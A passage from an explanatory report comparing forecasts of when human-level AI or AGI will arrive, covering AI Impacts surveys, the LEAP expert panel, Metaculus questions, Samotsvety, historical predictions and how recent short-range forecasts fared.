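This makes comparisons with other surveys easy to get wrong. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) extends the record back to 2012–13. They asked for years and reported the medians of the raw answers, which were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The raw 2023 answers to the same kind of question are almost the same, at 2028, 2043 and 2073. Comparing Müller and Bostrom's 2040 with AI Impacts' 2061 could therefore wrongly suggest that by 2016 researchers expected HLMI much later than before.

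The match is partly luck, because Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of HLMI and many of their respondents had attended a conference on AGI. The conference group's median was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Still, there is little reason to believe that researchers' expectations swung back and forth by 20 years between 2012 and 2024, as the headline dates alone suggest.

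### Asking about tasks or about occupations

Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) produces a larger gap in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2016, the 50% date for FAOL was 75 years later than the date for HLMI. The difference grew to 104 years in 2022 and has since narrowed to 56. AI Impacts again assigned the questions at random, so the same community of researchers in effect holds two incompatible views about when machines will be able to do all human work.

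The questions differ in some ways besides the word. Only the HLMI version tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents also have to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher will be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs.

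It isn't obvious whether the HLMI or the FAOL answer deserves more trust. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of physical work and other obstacles that they overlook when they read "every task", but it may also make them focus on one unusual job and neglect what they know about the general pace of progress. For a third estimate, AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier dates only weakly, because reaching human level in one area, such as translation, is much easier than automating every job.

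The 2023 survey's forecast for 2045 depends heavily on which question was asked. Interpolating between the published points of its curves gives a chance of a little under 50% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the end of that year, and about 16% for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

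### Pooling the answers

To resolve this, Adamczewski treats the two questions as two wordings of one and combines the answers, giving each equal weight. He also uses the median of the curves instead of their average, so for each year, half of the respondents gave a higher chance than the combined figure and half gave a lower one.

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
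| HLMI only, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL median is six years earlier than the one AI Impacts published.)

In the last row, the pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. This results from the switch from average to median, since simple pooling could not produce it. Extreme answers, including those from people who think full automation may take many centuries, pull an average toward them, while a median largely ignores how extreme they are. Extreme answers also affect the average at the early end. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean answer was 12% and the median only 2%, because a minority gave high probabilities.

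The pooled range from 2048 to 2103 therefore makes researchers' opinions look more uniform than they are. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and that he chose it mainly for mathematical convenience. The median describes a typical researcher, but the average is safer for deciding how much to prepare for early arrival, because the minority who expect it soon may be right.

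One problem with pooling the questions is that the resulting date, 2073, lies between two answers and may not be what anyone believes. He replies that AI Impacts already pools the answers given as years with those given as probabilities, which also disagree. That is fair, but about 60 years is a large gap to average. The combined curve is probably best treated as a reason not to quote 2047 by itself.

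Adamczewski's firmest advice is not to reduce the survey to a median. The median forecast for HLMI is 2047, but the underlying curve gives a 20% chance that it arrives by 2031 and a 20% chance that it takes until after 2110. A reader who sees only the median will naturally expect HLMI around 2047 and miss these earlier and later possibilities, which call for very different preparations.

A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In the pooled data, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, with relatively few in between.

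AI Impacts' charts show a narrow band around the average curve, which marks how precisely the survey measured that average. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because nearly four times as many people replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that the thinner band doesn't mean respondents' forecasts had converged.

### How much weight the dates deserve

The newest survey answers are two years old, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Since researchers gave them, the best models' time horizon has grown about 60-fold. A survey taken now would probably give an earlier date for HLMI, but how much earlier is hard to guess. The date moved one year over a six-year period, then 13 years in 14 months.

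In October 2026 the publication Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, yet 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition is far easier to meet than HLMI's, which includes all physical work, so the poll can't serve as a fifth point in the series.

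AI Impacts' sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it finds respondents. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models and may know better what will exist in a year, so having too few of them could make the survey's dates too late. But they also have commercial and personal reasons to believe in rapid progress, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

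A more basic worry is that researchers can know how to build AI without knowing how to predict its progress. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, an order that now looks wrong.

AI Impacts concedes that its respondents disagree too widely for most of them to be close to the truth, but argues that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, because their mistakes partly cancel. Even a large sample doesn't remove a mistake they share, and question wording can shift the forecasts of thousands of researchers together by decades, though it has no bearing on the future. People with more practice at forecasting might be less easily swayed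 by wording, which is one reason to consult panels that include superforecasters.

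## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels and prediction platforms go back to the same people and often ask them to explain their reasoning. Some also recruit people for their past accuracy, or score forecasts once the outcome is known. AI Impacts, by contrast, surveys a mostly new set of researchers each time and doesn't score their answers.

Scoring works best for events a few months away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. A forecast of AGI in 2050 covers a period nearly 30 times as long as those 300 days. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. Even over short periods,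 superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts have, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The expert median of 2050 for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

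For many questions, each person gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, so the institute can compare how unsure people are with how much they disagree. Across these questions in the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 51%. Some disagreements were very large. For example, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10%.

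LEAP usually reports the middle expert's answer at each point, so its AGI range of 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. If the AGI question has the same even split between uncertainty and disagreement, and the split is of variance, as is usual, including disagreement would multiply the range by about 1.4 (the square root of 2), from 26 years to about 37. AI Impacts averages its respondents' whole curves, so its ranges already include both uncertainty and disagreement. They would be wider than LEAP's even if the two groups held identical views.

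### The April–May 2026 survey

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first from which it published forecast dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets a limit on cost and requires a system to "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", measured against 2025 performance.

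A footnote to the same post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but it doesn't require success in every occupation.

Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for the agreement is 2050 (2039–2065) and the superforecasters' is 2047.

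A majority of the panel decides the question, so each panelist has to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. The word "every" makes a long argument likely, because a single occupation in which AI still falls short would justify a "no". The panelists therefore probably expect the technology itself somewhat earlier than 2050, though an easily impressed panel could also declare AGI too soon.

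The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. On METR's trend, AI would reach that level by early 2027 at either of the usual doubling times, so the panelists evidently expected progress to slow sharply or didn't rely on the trend. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that LEAP experts had also underestimated progress on an earlier coding benchmark.

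### Changes of mind since 2025

The spring survey was the first to repeat an earlier LEAP question. In mid-2025 panelists had used the Technological Richter Scale to estimate AI's impact by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so a change in membership can't explain the result. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

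The overall shift was modest because people moved in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The survey measures expected impact, so it doesn't show how much the panel's AGI dates have moved.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

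But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of panelists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the share is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

Her answer is more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress. People with quite different views about AI could therefore all answer 23%.

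Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake in November 2025. One post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), quotes the question's wording and also objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. The institute corrected its paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

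The correction fixed the description, but it could not change the answers of forecasters who had misread the question, which was more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it, and nobody knows how many others gave their own probability instead of a predicted share.

The institute asked about a vote because no authority will announce in 2030 which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. The AGI question relies on a vote for a similar reason, but it asks for the chance that a majority will form and the year it would do so, which avoids confusing vote shares with probabilities.

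### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute had collected forecasts about AGI before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of catastrophes and related developments. They worked in teams through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

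For one question, AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed. For another, forecasters dated "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a Turing test, judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversing with both. Hadshar gives the medians:

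| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Advanced AI, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

At most 15 experts answered the AGI question, five of them AI specialists. All the forecasts were made by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

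The teams' written arguments help explain the disagreement. Forecasters who gave early dates mostly projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who gave late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI and its many failed optimistic predictions. Some teams also disagreed about whether AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough or just larger versions of existing systems.

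By 2026 superforecasters were much less sceptical. Their LEAP forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that the panel will recognise AGI by 2047, about twice the chance that superforecasters in the tournament gave to Bostrom recognising it by 2050. Experts put the chance of recognition by 2050 at 45.5% in the tournament and about 40% on LEAP. The two questions define AGI differently and were answered by different people, so small differences between the results mean little. But the large gap between experts and superforecasters has closed, mainly because the superforecasters' figure rose.

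### Samotsvety

Samotsvety (2023), a small group of competitive forecasters, defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test against judges trying hard to expose it. The human competing with it would be in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. Members were to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore edge cases.

In January 2023 eight members gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Six of them had medians between 2034 and 2039, and the other two had medians of 2050 and 2060. Each member was very uncertain, and even the narrowest forecast ran from 2025 (10% chance) to 2075 (90% chance). Two members gave no 90% date because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

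The group had earlier given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years (by late 2042). It called this "a bit lower" than the new forecast, but the new average median was 2041, which implies about a 50% chance by late 2042.

Part of the change came from relying less on rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the length of the wait so far:

chance within *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

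Here *n* is the number of years without success. Counting from 1956, when AI research became a field, the rule gives a 23% chance of AGI in the 20 years after 2022. It uses no information about how good AI has become. Some members still gave such rules substantial weight, but the group had moved toward imagining progress year by year, including possible interruptions such as a war over Taiwan. Members had also spent more time using the latest AI systems.

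Most of Samotsvety's forecasting record is on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. 80,000 Hours also notes that Samotsvety's members, unlike superforecasters in general, were selected for their interest in AI. Eli Lifland, one of the group's leaders, later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### Metaculus from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Two of its questions supply many of the AGI dates that appear in the press. The older one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its early wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the target simply AGI but conceded that the criteria set "an arguably somewhat lower bar". A single system would have to:

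- pass a fairly undemanding kind of Turing test
- score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

If people disagreed about whether a system qualified, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

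The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August with harder criteria, most of which are listed in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and has judges who set difficult questions, average 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. The last requirement is a coding test, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

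The early forecasts for the weaker question moved very fast. In July 2023 its median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The table gives the later medians, with 25% and 75% points in brackets where available:

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
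| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | – | January 2032 (July 2027–April 2043) | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | October 2027 (December 2025–March 2032) | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029–June 2041) | Metaculus |
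| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) | Metaculus |

Metaculus's median date for general AI moved one to three years later between February and October 2025, depending on which of the two medians on its February pages is the starting point. The median then moved more than two years earlier within a few months in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) found a similar pattern among well-known individual forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. According to the post, forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now.

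The weaker question had not resolved by the end of January 2026 and was still open later that year. This may be due more to its criteria than to the limits of AI. A developer has little reason to keep SAT exams out of its training data or to organise a Turing test, so even if the required abilities are modest, a system might have them for some time before anyone demonstrates them.

The latest median on a third Metaculus question, about how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Superintelligence could still come before general AI as Metaculus defines it, because a superintelligence without a suitable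 robot would fail the model-car test.

### How easier criteria bring dates forward

An AI that met LEAP's definition would be able to pass nearly all of Metaculus's tests, apart from the robot task. A system that passed those tests might still be unable to run an accounts department. If one achievement guarantees another, the second can't come later:

chance of the easier milestone by year *t* ≥ chance of the harder one by year *t*

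The leading models already score close to or above the 90% on the MMLU exam that the general AI question requires. The remaining requirements depend heavily on passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, bettors in a tiny market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put a 76% chance on the system that resolves the question not deserving to be called AGI.

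The size of the effect is easiest to estimate when the same group dates two milestones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median for the four tests of advanced AI was 2060. Interpolating between their answers to the Bostrom question gives an even chance of AGI by about 2077, 17 years later. The experts' dates were 2046 and about 2056. On Metaculus, the gap between weakly general and general AI was 12 years in October 2022 and about three in the second half of 2026.

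Different criteria could therefore explain much, but probably not all, of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and LEAP's median for AGI. LEAP's date includes the time its panelists need to reach agreement. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely to take part.

Stricter wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because general ability is hard to reduce to a list of tests. *Forecasting AGI* compares Metaculus with a Manifold market that defines AGI as AI that can perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". That definition is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but someone still has to judge whether a system qualifies. Bostrom would have made that judgment in the tournament, and forecasters make it on LEAP.

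## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, so the evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from older predictions and short-range forecasts. Some old predictions gave dates for human-level AI that have now passed, and all of those were too early. In more recent forecasts of test results, revenue and risks a year or two ahead, most of the large errors went the other way, because AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

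### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of the famous early predictions and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers at the time believed that playing great chess required the essence of human intelligence, so a machine that mastered chess would be close to mastering everything else.

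The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that machine intelligence would start to grow explosively in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. All three dates were 16 to 24 years away when he gave them.

Some of the best-known quotations are poor evidence. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible movement or face-to-face contact. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had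 written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, so the early forecasts were too optimistic even without the doubtful quotations.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year mark has since passed, so nearly 60% have now proved wrong, but the rest could still be right. The founders' predictions are famous partly because they were bold, and they make the field look more optimistic than it was.

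### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of special skill.

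They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet doesn't record who was an expert. It has a column for the method behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently read that as a label for the person. At least five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, therefore appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong redid the analysis by occupation:

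| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, then, although people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The tendency to predict AI about 20 years away still appears after the correction but looks weaker among mainstream AI researchers. Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from just three groups of people, so the 95 predictions represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

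A habit of always predicting the same wait can't explain why the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank so much over the later surveys of AI researchers. But the latest wait reported in Portfolio is 18 years, which is within the range forecasters commonly choose. If researchers surveyed in the early 2030s still predict 18 years, habit will be the likelier explanation.

Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts even without the spreadsheet. People develop good judgment at tasks they repeat often if they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts the year of human-level AI gets no such feedback.

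### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Short-range surveys do provide feedback. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, about where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had found the survey through social media or the newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI than most researchers. Epoch AI analysed the results:

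| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% | too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
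| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

Timing contributed a lot to the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score beat, a year early, the median forecast of respondents who answered before the announcement.

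Some errors came from misjudging companies, not technology. Many respondents thought developers would avoid publicising high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. But the growth range that many respondents used also went no higher than tripling, while revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have produced only $19 billion.

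About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. The result fell within 87% of these intervals for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These respondents were, if anything, too cautious about SWE-bench and clearly overconfident about revenue.

### Who was too slow

More cautious forecasters did worse. In 2025 Todd joined the expert panel LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

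In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Todd argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge. Still, the panel set its questions before anyone knew the answers, and he criticizes his own forecasts too. He attributes their errors to two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points instead of as ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal gain from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%.

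### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. It includes many numerical predictions meant to be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

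OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. A plain average gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The pace for coding time horizons is 1.04 when measured against a typical run of their original model, but 0.66 against the curve they had published, which contained an error.

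The forecast of how much AI would speed up research scored especially badly. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because the help was growing more slowly.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would start between March and October 2027 and finish between about April 2028 and March 2029, if the later stages run late by the same proportion as the early ones. The grades can't test that assumption because they cover only the build-up. The date hasn't yet arrived for the scenario's most contested prediction, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence within a year.

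### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The work took thousands of agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. It was the second Millennium problem to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

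On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's Claude model for about six weeks. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes their joint statement, which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Anthropic has since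 used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, Mowshowitz reports.

Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, though he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. OpenAI's agents worked more independently, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an approach he and Alpöge had developed. OpenAI denied having access to their work. These disputes affect who deserves credit, but they barely change the size of the forecasting error, which was nearly three decades.

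Other forecasters also missed it:

- In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That put the date around 2050, so it moved about four years *later* by the next survey, while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier.
- LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues report. The panel's figure for 2027 was 10%.
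- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off".
- In mid-2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may stay open for some time.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to get it right. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

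A single event can't refute a 10% forecast, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a large gap between hard exercises with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but it turned out to be small. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it depended on an unknown insight. They thought such forecasts needed much wider error bars than forecasts of steady engineering work.

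People disagree about what the breakthrough means for AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who decide after each AI milestone that it never mattered. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

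The mathematics results are better evidence of general progress than chess was, because Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject, while chess computers could only play chess. Some caution is still reasonable, since computers mastered chess without coming close to general intelligence, and the mathematics results come from a field where a computer can check the answers.

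### Where forecasters were right or too fast

According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI would get much better very quickly, which has come true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which so far hasn't.

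AI companies can beat every revenue forecast for a while without a visible effect on economic growth, because $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output. If their revenue kept doubling every year, it would pass 5% of current world output in about six years, so the lack of an effect so far is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

AI company leaders have made several predictions that did not come true on time. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it tracks and counted only one as a hit, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the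 end of 2025.

The ledger's hit rate of one in five looks worse than Todd's assessment of the leaders mainly because he gives credit for predictions that come true up to a year late. The ledger is also a selection of the most prominent predictions, so its hit rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.

Grades given to forecasts can go out of date quickly too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It puts AI revenue well behind his figure of about $100 billion a year, citing roughly $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together in spring 2026. By Todd's figures, the two companies' combined revenue had more than doubled by July. The scorecard leaves the AGI prediction open.

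### What short-range errors say about AGI dates

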